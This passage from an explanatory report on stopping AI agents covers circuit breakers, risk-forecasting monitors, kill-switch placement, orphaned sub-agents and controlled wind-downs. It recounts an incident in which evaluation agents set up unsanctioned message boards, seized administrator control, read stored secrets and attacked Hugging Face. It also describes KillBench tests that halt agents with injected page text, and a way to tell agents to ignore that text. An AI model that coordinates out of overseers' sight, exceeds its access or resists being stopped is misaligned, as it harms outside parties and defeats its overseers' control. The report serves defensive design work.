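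Refusing a single call can even help a legitimate run. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small programs to check a call's arguments and the state of a database before allowing the call. On a benchmark that scores the final state of the database, these checks could raise the success rate by blocking wrong entries that would have made the task unrecoverable. *Sapien* also gives the agent the policy and the reasoning behind it. This may help the agent find a permitted route when the policy is too strict, or return to the user's task after an injected instruction has diverted it. It would also show a hijacked agent what it can still do, which is a reason to count refusals and escalate when there are many.

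The response has to depend on what the agent is about to do as well as on how many alarms have gone off. Slowing the agent won't stop it from leaking the payroll by email, since one message is enough. Before an irreversible step with that much potential for harm, even a weak signal justifies a pause, as long as the pause itself does no damage.

### Predicting a violation

Milder responses work best with some warning, which *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tries to provide. The paper describes an agent that reads customer records, saves them to a file and emails the team a summary that still contains raw customer data. Each step looks acceptable by itself, so a monitor that judges steps one at a time may pass them all.

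Throughout a run, their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. These have five, four and three levels respectively, and twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". A run that reaches "violated" stays there because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

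Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probability of moving from each risk level to each other level in one step, using recorded runs. If *P* is the matrix of these probabilities, the chance that a run at level *i* will violate within *h* steps is the entry of *Pʰ* in row *i* and the column for "violated". A run at the second level, "mild", had a 13% chance of violating on its next step and a 46% chance within five. The monitor looks up this chance after each proposed action and intervenes when the chance exceeds a threshold.

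The chance of a violation within five steps depended heavily on the kind of task. It was 85% for an agent at "mild" in research and communication tasks, but below 5% at every level in system administration and debugging. The monitor therefore uses a separate matrix for each of four task categories, and someone has to specify which category a run belongs to.

Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet carrying out 40 tasks in simulated environments. They fitted the matrices to 285 runs and tested the monitor on the other 72. It flagged 36 of the 38 runs that ended in a violation (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps beforehand, and 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately flagged 52.6% of the runs with violations and 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing that model the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

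Task category may account for much of the monitor's success. Over the full set of runs, all 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 others. A rule that flagged every run in the first two categories before it started would have caught 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%). The monitor did about as well, so the test gives little evidence that tracking a run step by step works better than using the task category alone.

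The labels are also crude, because the rules that define a violation depend on which tools the agent used and how sensitive the files were, but not on what it wrote. An agent that removed every customer's name before sending the summary would still count as a violator, and Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. The monitor's forecasts use the same rules, so it is partly predicting the output of rules it already applies.

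More than half of the test runs ended in a violation, a far higher share than in a typical company. If 10 of a company's 10,000 daily runs were harmful, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 9.5 correct flags a day and almost 1,200 false ones. The test included only 34 safe runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as low as 5% or as high as 27%. A monitor like this might be good enough to decide which runs to slow down or restrict, but not which to halt.

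### Breakers for a market of agents

Breakers on individual agents can miss harm that many agents cause together, as when the fifty purchasing agents all bought at once, each within its own cap. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes breakers for whole markets in which agents trade services with one another. These would trip on signals such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, or a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools.

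The response comes in tiers. The mildest raises transaction costs or imposes rate limits on particular fast-moving agents or on one part of the market. The most severe pauses all non-essential activity. A halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full activity resumes only after the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, brought under control. Tomašev and colleagues give no thresholds and report no trials. They also do not say which activity is essential, which would be the most contested question in a real pause.

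US stock exchanges adopted halts of this kind in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

China introduced a tighter version at the start of 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300 index, up or down, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a Bank of Finland review, reports that the breaker stopped trading on 4 January, its first day in use, and again on 7 January, half an hour after the market opened. The regulator suspended it that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman: "The negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect." The spokesman also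 denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump, and BOFIT points to the approaching end of a ban on share sales by major shareholders as another cause.

One explanation for the failure is that shareholders who expect a halt sell early for fear of being stuck with their shares. Their selling pushes the price closer to the threshold and frightens others into selling. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues derived it from a mathematical model of a market, then looked for it in trading data for S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the index approached the threshold, prices swung more widely and trading increased. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related pull on individual shares in China.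 The pull was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a halt, though only a small group of shares was involved.

The four US trading halts of March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, are evidence on the other side. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, rather than rushing to trade, and that prices steadied afterwards. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Both bodies represent exchanges and were assessing the exchanges' own rules. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is also favourable overall, but finds that prices swung more widely immediately after trading reopened. The index closed below the 7% trigger level on three of the four days, though it never fell as far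 as 13%.

Agents might rush to transact before a halt if they can tell that it is close, would lose something by being caught in it, and can bring their transactions forward. Purchasing agents with deadlines could easily meet all three conditions. A rush might then be worse than on a stock exchange, because Tomašev and colleagues propose the number of transactions as a trigger, and every hurried purchase would add to that number. They expect agents to keep their activity just below a fixed threshold instead, so they propose hiding the trigger conditions and changing them over time. That would also make a rush harder to time, but honest operators could no longer plan to stay within the limit.

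Changing the signal that triggers a halt may also help. In the theoretical model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by price volatility causes a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by the price level. Vereckey reports that Chen advises looking for direct evidence that a market has stopped working. For a market of agents, that could mean counting failed or reversed transactions, which busy but healthy trading would not increase much.

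China's experience also suggests two precautions that don't depend on the magnet effect. BOFIT notes that the breaker would have halted trading 20 times in the previous summer. A builder can run the same check on an agent's past logs before switching a breaker on, and widen any threshold that would have tripped every few days. A builder can also leave more room between thresholds. China's were two percentage points apart, while the first two US ones are six apart. If the invoice agent slows down at its fifth new account and halts at its sixth, nobody has time to look at the payments in between.

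## Placing the stop so that it reaches the whole system

An agent's work usually runs on several machines, often owned by different firms, so stopping one machine can leave the others running. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the underlying processors, and the power supply. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe similar "intervention levels", from physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. The intervention owner can act narrowly or broadly at each level, for example by blocking one network address or cutting the connections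 between many.

### One system, halted at each place in turn

Suppose the company has expanded its invoice agent. The orchestrator now runs on server A and has started five sub-agents, each a separate program that pays a share of the day's invoices. Sub-agents 1 to 3 run on server A, and sub-agents 4 and 5 run on server B. A scheduler at the cloud provider will start a new run at 6 p.m. At 10 a.m. the finance manager learns of a fraud and wants everything to stop. The bank has already accepted six transfers, which it will send at noon.

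| Intervention | What stops | What carries on | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close access to the model | New output for the orchestrator and all five sub-agents | Tool calls the model has already output; the 6 p.m. run, if access is back by then | The model's provider, or the company by cancelling its own key |
| End the orchestrator's process | The starting of new sub-agents | All five sub-agents; the 6 p.m. run | The company |
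| Revoke the bank credential | New transfers by every agent that uses it, including the 6 p.m. run | Reading mail and writing to suppliers | The company or the bank |
| Refuse all the agent's calls at the gateway | Every action that passes through the gateway | Model charges; any tool the agents can reach directly | Whoever runs the gateway |
| Cut server A's network connections | All outside contact for the orchestrator and sub-agents 1 to 3 | Sub-agents 4 and 5; the 6 p.m. run | The company or the cloud provider |
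| Switch off server A | The orchestrator and sub-agents 1 to 3 | Sub-agents 4 and 5; the 6 p.m. run, on another server | The company or the cloud provider |
| Cut power to the data centre | Everything in the building, including other customers' work | Anything that runs elsewhere | The data centre or the electricity utility |

In every row, the bank still sends the six transfers at noon unless someone asks it not to. Stopping the agent at any of these places does not undo a message, order or payment that has already left the agent's environment. Perez calls such effects the "blind spot" of stopping.

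Closing access to the model also takes effect with a delay. If the latest response from each of five sub-agents contained two transfers, the programs running them could still execute those ten transfers after access is closed. An orchestrator set to switch to a second provider when the first fails would keep running.

Ending the orchestrator's process is the least effective way to stop the agents in this system, because the five sub-agents run their own loops and can finish their work without it. Many servers also run software that automatically restarts crashed programs, and it may treat the killed orchestrator as a crash and restart it.

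Revoking the bank credential stops the agent on both servers and on the evening run because the bank checks the credential. But a bank may issue temporary session keys that stay valid after the main credential is revoked, so the company should find out in advance whether its bank does this. It also helps to give the agent its own credential, since revoking one it shares with staff would stop their payments too. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security firm DigiCert advises companies to list all their agents and give each workload its own identity, so that they can revoke its access separately.

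A gateway that all tool calls must pass through is the best single place to stop this system. One rule there blocks the orchestrator, the five sub-agents and the evening run, whichever server they are on. The rule has to cover every tool, because an agent blocked from one tool may switch to another. The rule also fails if a sub-agent can open its own internet connection.

Cutting the network leaves the programs running. They may keep retrying and resume their work once the connection returns, so staff should end them before reconnecting the server. Cutting the power ends them, but Perez warns that it can corrupt the logs needed to work out what happened. Narrower control of the hardware is possible in principle. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues mention disconnecting a single chip, and researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless someone renews their permission to run.

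The finance manager therefore needs to combine several of these. Blocking the gateway comes first because it takes effect everywhere immediately. Staff can then revoke the bank credential, cancel the 6 p.m. run, end the programs on both servers and ask the bank to withhold the six transfers. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues also recommend that whoever orders a stop decide how to verify it. The gateway's log would miss anything that bypassed the gateway, so verification here means also checking both servers for leftover programs and confirming with the bank that no new transfers have arrived.

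### Sub-agents and orphans

A sub-agent that keeps running after its parent has stopped is an orphan. Some coding tools already have a similar problem. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats agents as operating systems, notes that Claude and Gemini leave background processes behind, while OpenAI's Codex cleans them up.

Other systems keep work running on purpose. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a program for running agents, a session continues after the user disconnects. This suits long jobs, but it means a user cannot stop the agent by closing the window. Messages to an inactive sub-agent also wait in a queue until it becomes active again. A payment instruction sent before a halt could therefore take effect after staff restart the system.

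The remedy is recursive shutdown, which passes a halt from an agent to the sub-agents it started, then to theirs, and so on. It requires a record of which agent started which, and that record should remain available even if any of those agents stops running. *L3M* (2026), another system for running agents, applies the idea when someone retires an agent. It removes the agent's authority, so nothing can run under that identity again, and retires all its descendants, starting with the deepest.

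Stopping sub-agents before their parents keeps each one attached to a known parent until it has ended, but a parent that retries failed sub-agents will start a replacement if it mistakes the halt for a failure. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents from small models, retries a failed sub-agent up to twice by default. The halt should therefore block the creation of new sub-agents before ending the existing ones.

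A stop command may still miss some sub-agents, for instance because the server they run on is not responding. Giving every sub-agent a fixed lifespan limits what the missed ones can do. If each must end within 15 minutes of starting, one that started at 9:50 will stop by 10:05 even if nobody can reach it. Software outside the sub-agent has to enforce the deadline, and any helper the sub-agent starts must inherit that deadline, because the work could continue indefinitely if each new helper got a fresh 15 minutes. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends time-limited credentials in IT Brew for much the same reason. A short lifespan also cuts off legitimate long tasks, so it has to fit the job.

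Capping the number of sub-agents makes it easier to stop them all, because there are fewer to find. *EffGen* allows three levels of nesting and five sub-agents at a time by default. If the limit of five applied to each parent rather than to the whole run, three levels would allow 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes recursive shutdown, limited lifespans for orphans and caps on the number of agents among its controls. It also separates deployments by who governs the agents. An organisation that governs all the agents can act on the whole system unilaterally. No single organisation can do this when several share an environment under agreed rules, and the open internet may have no common authority at all. If sub-agent 5 were a service run by a supplier, the company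 could stop sending it work but would have to ask the supplier to shut it down.

Such requests can go unanswered. Perez cites the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. That effort depended on voluntary help from antivirus vendors, domain registries and service providers. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

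### The July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face shows how far apart the different stops can be. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them an internal research model that it did not intend to release. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) cites an investigation by METR, an AI research institute, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days.

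OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the tests. According to its August technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity brought the store down, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store with tighter restrictions. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

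By the next day, agents had a new message board in the rebuilt store. OpenAI had disabled a service and some credentials, but it kept running the model, which had been in training while the earlier board was in use. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or its significance. Perez treats the channel through which agents communicate as another place to intervene, beyond the original six.

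The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but they still did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether a company was hosting it.

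Hugging Face could shut the agents out but could not stop them from running. OpenAI could, but it did not know that its agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected, and its evaluations continued in the meantime.

OpenAI's staff received an alert about unusual activity at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets from an internal credential store and created a new administrator account. One group of agents also solved its assigned exercise at 17:34.

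Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had left behind. The new administrator account lasted until 00:55 the next morning. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and ended six clusters of processes that agents had started. They also prevented the evaluation from launching again and, at first, blocked all outgoing network access from the research environment's workloads.

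The same day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its own systems. This was the first evidence linking the two cases, and it came nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

After dealing with the runs, OpenAI began shutting down the model itself. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which was still in light use when staff found it. So even a developer that controlled the machines and the weights took ten days from the alert to find every running copy. OpenAI is now building tools to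 identify and halt evaluations across the company, and to end them automatically if on-call staff do not respond.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found signs that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and begun probing the site on 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event, but other researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them.

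Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues say the first question to answer before ordering a stop is where the incident originated. In July, nobody could determine where the attack on Hugging Face originated while it was under way.

### Halting an agent that someone else runs

Many website owners are in Hugging Face's position: they can refuse an agent entry but can't reach its orchestrator or model. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether an owner could halt such an agent by placing text on a page for it to read. Its benchmark, KillBench, contains 550 malicious prompts covering eight kinds of harm, such as collecting personal data and scanning a site for weaknesses. It also contains 250 harmless tasks to show whether the text stops legitimate agents too.

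The researchers tested four kinds of text, each placed on the second page an agent visited. The first was a direct command to stop, written like a prompt injection. The second was a legal notice that cited computer-misuse laws. The third was a string of characters optimised to make a model refuse. The fourth, called AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that would lead the model to treat its own task as illegitimate.

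The main measure is the percentage of runs in which the agent stopped as soon as it encountered the text, before any harmful action. It excludes runs in which the model refused before seeing the text. Across thirteen combinations of model and agent design, AutoGuard averaged 47.1%, the direct command 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. AutoGuard's best result was 98.11%, against an agent that used Grok-4.3 and could see images of the page.

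These averages hide large differences between agents. Averaged over the four texts, the rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 but 8.9% for Gemma 4, an open model from Google. A malicious operator can also easily tell an agent to ignore stop signals on web pages. With that instruction, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4% and the direct command's to 7.7%.

AutoGuard also halted 39.47% of runs by a version of the open model Qwen modified to remove its refusals, even though this version never refused a task on its own. Lee and colleagues suggest that the modification changed how the model responds to users' requests but had little effect on how it responds to page content. The legal notice, which relied on the model obeying the law, halted almost none of its runs.

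The larger problem is that the text also stops agents doing harmless tasks. An agent using GPT-5.2 completed 78.66% of these tasks without any text, 22% with AutoGuard on the page, and 0.8% with the direct command. If 10,000 such agents visited a site and 100 were malicious, then at the rates measured for GPT-5.2, AutoGuard would halt about 50 of the malicious ones and cause about 5,600 of the others to fail. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where misuse does most damage, such as payment or bulk-export pages. That is reasonable for pages that outside agents have no legitimate reason to visit.

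Halt rates in real use would probably be lower, because the experiment ensured that every agent read the text, while a real agent might never open that page or might drop the text when shortening the page. The experiment ran each combination only once, and newer models may behave differently. The text also works through the same weakness as prompt injection, so developers who train their agents to ignore instructions on web pages, to protect them from attacks, will also weaken this kind of switch.

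For now, an outsider is better off blocking the agent's account, credentials or network address, because these measures don't depend on the agent complying. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke similarly advises IT Brew's readers to control their own agents and keep other people's out. Rebholz compares a universal kill switch for AI to shutting down the internet globally.

### Models that anyone can run

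Someone who runs an agent on a company's hosted model can lose access to it, as happened to OpenAI's own researchers in July. A fraudster who downloads an openly released model and runs it on a computer at home can't be cut off this way, and also controls the orchestrator, the gateway and the machine. Others can then intervene only through the internet connection, the electricity supply or the defences of whoever the agent contacts. If the fraudster rents a server, the cloud provider can switch it off, but someone has to identify the server first.

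Removing a model's files from a download site stops new downloads there but leaves existing copies untouched. Perez found no AI law or standard directed at these sites. A developer who wanted to withdraw a model would also have to trace every modified version, such as the Qwen model in KillBench, which was the most popular of its kind on Hugging Face.

If the agents in July had been running on a downloaded model, Hugging Face could still have taken the same steps to expel them. But the later steps, from ending the runs to locking away the weights, would have been up to an unknown operator who might not have wanted to stop.

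Defenders also use open models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the data from leaving the company. A switch that could disable every copy of GLM-5.2 could have ended that investigation.

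## Stopping mid-task without causing further damage

Stopping every part of a system can still do harm, because it ends useful work along with the fault. Computing has traditionally not accounted for this. Foster (2026) notes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that operating systems treat the end of a program as "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed". That is fine for a calculation, which can be run again, but an agent stopped mid-task may leave changes to the outside world unfinished.

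### Four kinds of harm

Half-finished changes are the most familiar problem. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 supplier records to a new database and someone kills it after 6,000. If the payment software already reads the new database, it can't find 4,000 suppliers. Staff who notice may start correcting records in the old database, and soon neither database is right.

In a financial market, a half-finished change can get worse after the agent stops. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of shares and has sold $10 million of index futures, so that a gain on one roughly offsets a loss on the other. An agent told to close both positions is halted after selling $6 million of the shares but buying back only $2 million of the futures. The fund is left with $4 million of shares against $8 million of futures, and a 3% rise in the market would cost it about $120,000. It would have been protected from this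 loss if the agent had finished or never started.

A halt can also remove a function that others depend on. If an agent that adjusts a patient's insulin pump every five minutes stops, neither leaving the pump on nor turning it off is safe for every patient. The patient's blood sugar may fall dangerously low if the pump keeps its last setting, and will climb over the following hours if the pump stops too. Perez imagines an agent that allocates a country's electricity and diverts power to its own computing, taking down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Halting the agent ends the diversion, but the plants need days to recover and the population has no other supply. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider such effects on critical infrastructure.

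The agent's working state is easier to overlook. A coding agent may spend six hours ruling out eleven explanations for a fault and record them only in its conversation with the model. If the halt destroys that record, the next run will probably test some of those explanations again, and investigators will lose their best evidence of what the agent was doing.

Finally, a halt can affect people who had no part in the problem. If a cloud provider switches off a server because one customer's agent is attacking websites, every other customer on that server loses service. Everyone who used Claude Fable 5 lost service in this way in June 2026.

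### Stop categories

Machine builders have long had to decide how abruptly to stop a machine. According to a summary by Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop is controlled, and the power is cut only after the machine has come to rest. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

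Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as possible, so the arm can leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on that path until it stands still, which matters if a person or a furnace is beside it.

The categories translate to agents roughly as follows.

| Category | What happens to an agent | When to use it |
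|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff kill the orchestrator and revoke all credentials, whatever step the run has reached | An intruder controls the orchestrator, or damage is mounting by the second |
| 1 | The orchestrator completes or reverses the current step, saves a record, gives up its credentials and exits | Most emergencies |
| 2 | The orchestrator finishes the current step and waits, with its credentials and working state intact | Routine pauses, such as waiting for an approval |

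*Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, says that categories 0 and 1 are acceptable for a shutdown when there is danger, but category 2 is not. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the machine can move again. Similarly, a paused agent with live credentials can start again, for instance when a timer expires or a colleague clicks "resume" without knowing why it stopped. The pause that TechTarget calls "session quarantine" is therefore a poor response to suspected fraud unless staff also suspend the bank credential.

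A controlled stop needs a working controller. Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop when the safety-related parts of the control system have a fault, because those parts can no longer guide the arm to rest. For an agent, the orchestrator has to carry out the controlled stop. It is better not to ask the model to clean up, because its output may have caused the halt and it may also be unavailable. If an intruder has taken over the orchestrator, it can't be trusted to carry out a category 1 stop, and staff should cut it off immediately.

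A controlled stop can also do damage if it follows a fixed routine in the wrong circumstances. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. Perez recounts that California suspended the company's driverless permits. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking traffic, but here the car should have stayed where it was. An agent's wind-down routine likewise has to check the state of the task before it finishes or reverses anything.

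### The sequenced shutdown

Chemical plants have to shut down in a fixed order because the running process controls material in their vessels that may be under pressure, hot or still reacting. Designers work out the order in advance, and trained operators follow written procedures.

Perez describes several layers of protection. First, an operator responds to an alarm. If that fails, sensors and automatic valves bring the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. Relief valves and physical containment limit the damage if the automatic shutdown fails too. In a common design, the automatic valves also move to their safe positions when they lose power or signal, so a broken cable shuts the plant down.

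Even a planned shutdown is risky. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) describes startups and shutdowns as significantly more hazardous than normal operation in its *Safety Digest*. Staff carry out many unfamiliar procedures at these times. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018), the Board cites a 2010 study of oil refineries in which half of process safety incidents took place during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The figure doesn't separate shutdowns from startups, and an industry body that the Board also cites attributes most incidents to startups alone. A company that halts an agent should therefore take at least as much care when restarting it.

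An agent that stops mid-task leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and Perez argues that a clean stop must close each of these in turn. For the invoice agent, the orchestrator would first refuse new invoices and new sub-agents, so that the amount of unfinished work stops growing. It would then cancel the evening run and deal with the transfers in progress. Next it would save a list of what it had paid, cancelled and left open. It would give up the bank credential and exit last, because without the credential it could no longer cancel a transfer that the bank was holding until noon, and someone would have to telephone the bank.

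The sequence should end in a safe state, in which the agent can stay stopped without further harm. A system that has stopped moving may still be unsafe. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air pressure leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

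The firefighters shut down the engine correctly, but the engine was holding the train in place. Stopping an agent can also remove a safeguard. A trading agent may watch the market and sell shares if the price falls below a certain level. If the agent is halted, the fund still owns the shares, but nothing is watching the price. A builder can test a proposed safe state by asking what would happen if nobody touched the system for a weekend. The trading agent would pass if it had already placed the sell order with the exchange, where the order works without the agent.

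### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point in a task at which stopping leaves nothing half done. The trading agent could create checkpoints by trading in matched pairs, selling $500,000 of shares and then buying back $500,000 of futures. A halt between the two trades would leave at most $500,000 unprotected, and a 3% rise in the market would cost the fund about $15,000 instead of $120,000. Smaller pairs would reduce the potential loss further, but the fund would pay more in fees and take longer to close the position.

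Railways use stations as checkpoints. Perez explains that on current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where passengers can leave safely. A passenger in a smoke-filled carriage may not know this. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen, including children, climbed out onto the track.

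Someone who presses an agent's kill switch and sees the agent keep running for two minutes may try something more drastic, such as pulling out a cable during a database write. The switch should immediately confirm that the wind-down has begun and show how long it will take.

Checkpoints also protect the working state, as long as the orchestrator saves a copy of it at each one, outside the agent's process. But if an attacker's instructions entered the conversation at 2 p.m., a copy saved at 3 p.m. contains them, and an agent restored from it may resume the attack. Staff should keep the 3 p.m. copy as evidence and restore the agent from one saved before 2 p.m.

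### All-or-nothing transactions

Database transactions offer stronger protection. A transaction groups several changes so that the database makes either all of them or none. If the program stops halfway through, the database discards the partial changes.

It is usually better for the migration agent to move the 10,000 records in batches of 500, because putting them all in one transaction might lock out other users for an hour. The agent's progress should be recorded in the same transaction as each batch, so that a halt loses at most one unfinished batch and the next run can resume from there. The payment software should keep reading the old database until all twenty batches are complete and then switch over in a single step, so that a halt before the switch doesn't disrupt payments.

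A transaction covers only what the database controls. It can't undo a bank transfer, so the invoice agent could still pay an invoice twice after a halt. To prevent this, the orchestrator can record each payment with a unique reference before sending it. After a halt, the next run looks for payments with no recorded result and uses their references to ask the bank whether it received them. Many payment services also treat a second request with the same reference as a repeat of the first and don't pay again.

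### Compensating actions

Some steps can't be part of a transaction or wait until one ends. A compensating action can offset such a step after it has run. Suppose an agent has ordered parts, booked a courier and paid a deposit when it is halted. The orchestrator can recover the deposit, cancel the courier and then cancel the order. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If it cancelled the order first, the supplier might have no record of the order when asked to refund the deposit.

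The builder has to write the compensating action for each tool in advance and accept that some will be imperfect. A courier may charge for a late cancellation. Perez points out that reversing a completed trade is slow and costly, and doesn't fully restore the earlier position. There is no compensating action for an email that leaks the payroll.

Compensation also needs access, so the orchestrator can't request the refund if the halt revokes every credential. A separate recovery program can hold its own credential that lets it cancel and refund but not place orders or make payments. Staff can then revoke all of the agent's credentials immediately and still clean up afterwards. This also helps when an intruder has taken over the orchestrator, as long as the recovery program runs on a different machine.

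### Handing over to a backup or a person

When other people depend on an agent, something has to take over its function before or immediately after it stops. A doctor could choose a fixed rate for the insulin pump patient in advance. After ten minutes without an instruction, the pump would switch to that rate and alert a nurse. The fixed rate would be less precise than the agent's dosing, but it only has to be safe until the nurse arrives.

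Aviation regulators also allow for work already under way. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, its order applied to every airline in the country and took effect immediately, but it let aircraft already in the air complete their soonest planned landing.

A person who takes over needs to know what the agent has done, what is still open and what will happen if they do nothing. At the fund, a trader with authority to trade should receive the message "long $4 million of shares, short $8 million of futures, no orders outstanding". If the alert were only "agent halted", the trader would have to work out the position while the market moves. The agent should not hold a half-closed position at an hour, such as 3 a.m., when the company cannot have somebody available to take over.

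### No irreversible steps near a limit

Budgets and deadlines are foreseeable, so an agent need not be in the middle of something when it reaches one. The orchestrator can refuse to begin a step unless enough remains both to finish it and to clean up if it fails:

*remaining ≥ cost of the step + cost of the wind-down.*

The invoice agent has a three-hour limit per run. If a transfer and its bookkeeping take up to four minutes and a cancellation takes up to six more, the orchestrator should start no transfers in the last ten minutes. The agent can still read and file invoices during that time. The orchestrator should also reserve enough money and tool calls to finish or cancel a transfer. Sub-agents that share a budget each need their own reserve, for the same reason that parallel calls need separate holds.

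Railways work on the same principle. Perez notes that no regulation can shorten the distance a train needs to brake, so regulators limit speed and set the spacing between trains so there is always room to stop. But the rule for agents doesn't help when a kill switch or circuit breaker halts a run without notice. To limit the damage from a sudden halt, the orchestrator can allow only one irreversible step at a time across the whole run. This slows the work, but a halt will then interrupt at most one such step.

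### Stopping now or at the next checkpoint

With these remedies in place, whoever orders a halt can often choose between stopping immediately and waiting for the next checkpoint. Let *p* be the probability that the run is harmful, *r* the harm it does per minute if so, and *t* the minutes until the checkpoint. Waiting causes an expected harm of *p × r × t*. If *S* is the saving from a clean stop, an immediate stop is better only when

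*p × r × t > S*.

Suppose an alarm goes off while an agent is migrating a database without transactions. Stopping it immediately would cost $8,000 in repairs, while stopping at a checkpoint two minutes away would cost $200, so waiting saves *S* = $7,800. Because alarms are often false, staff put the probability that the run is harmful, *p*, at 5%. They estimate that a harmful run would do *r* = $1,000 of damage a minute. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.05 × $1,000 × 2 = $100, far less than the $7,800 saved. Even if staff were certain that the run was harmful, waiting two minutes would cost only $2,000. At 5%, stopping at once would be justified only if the checkpoint were more than 156 minutes away or the harm exceeded $78,000 a minute.

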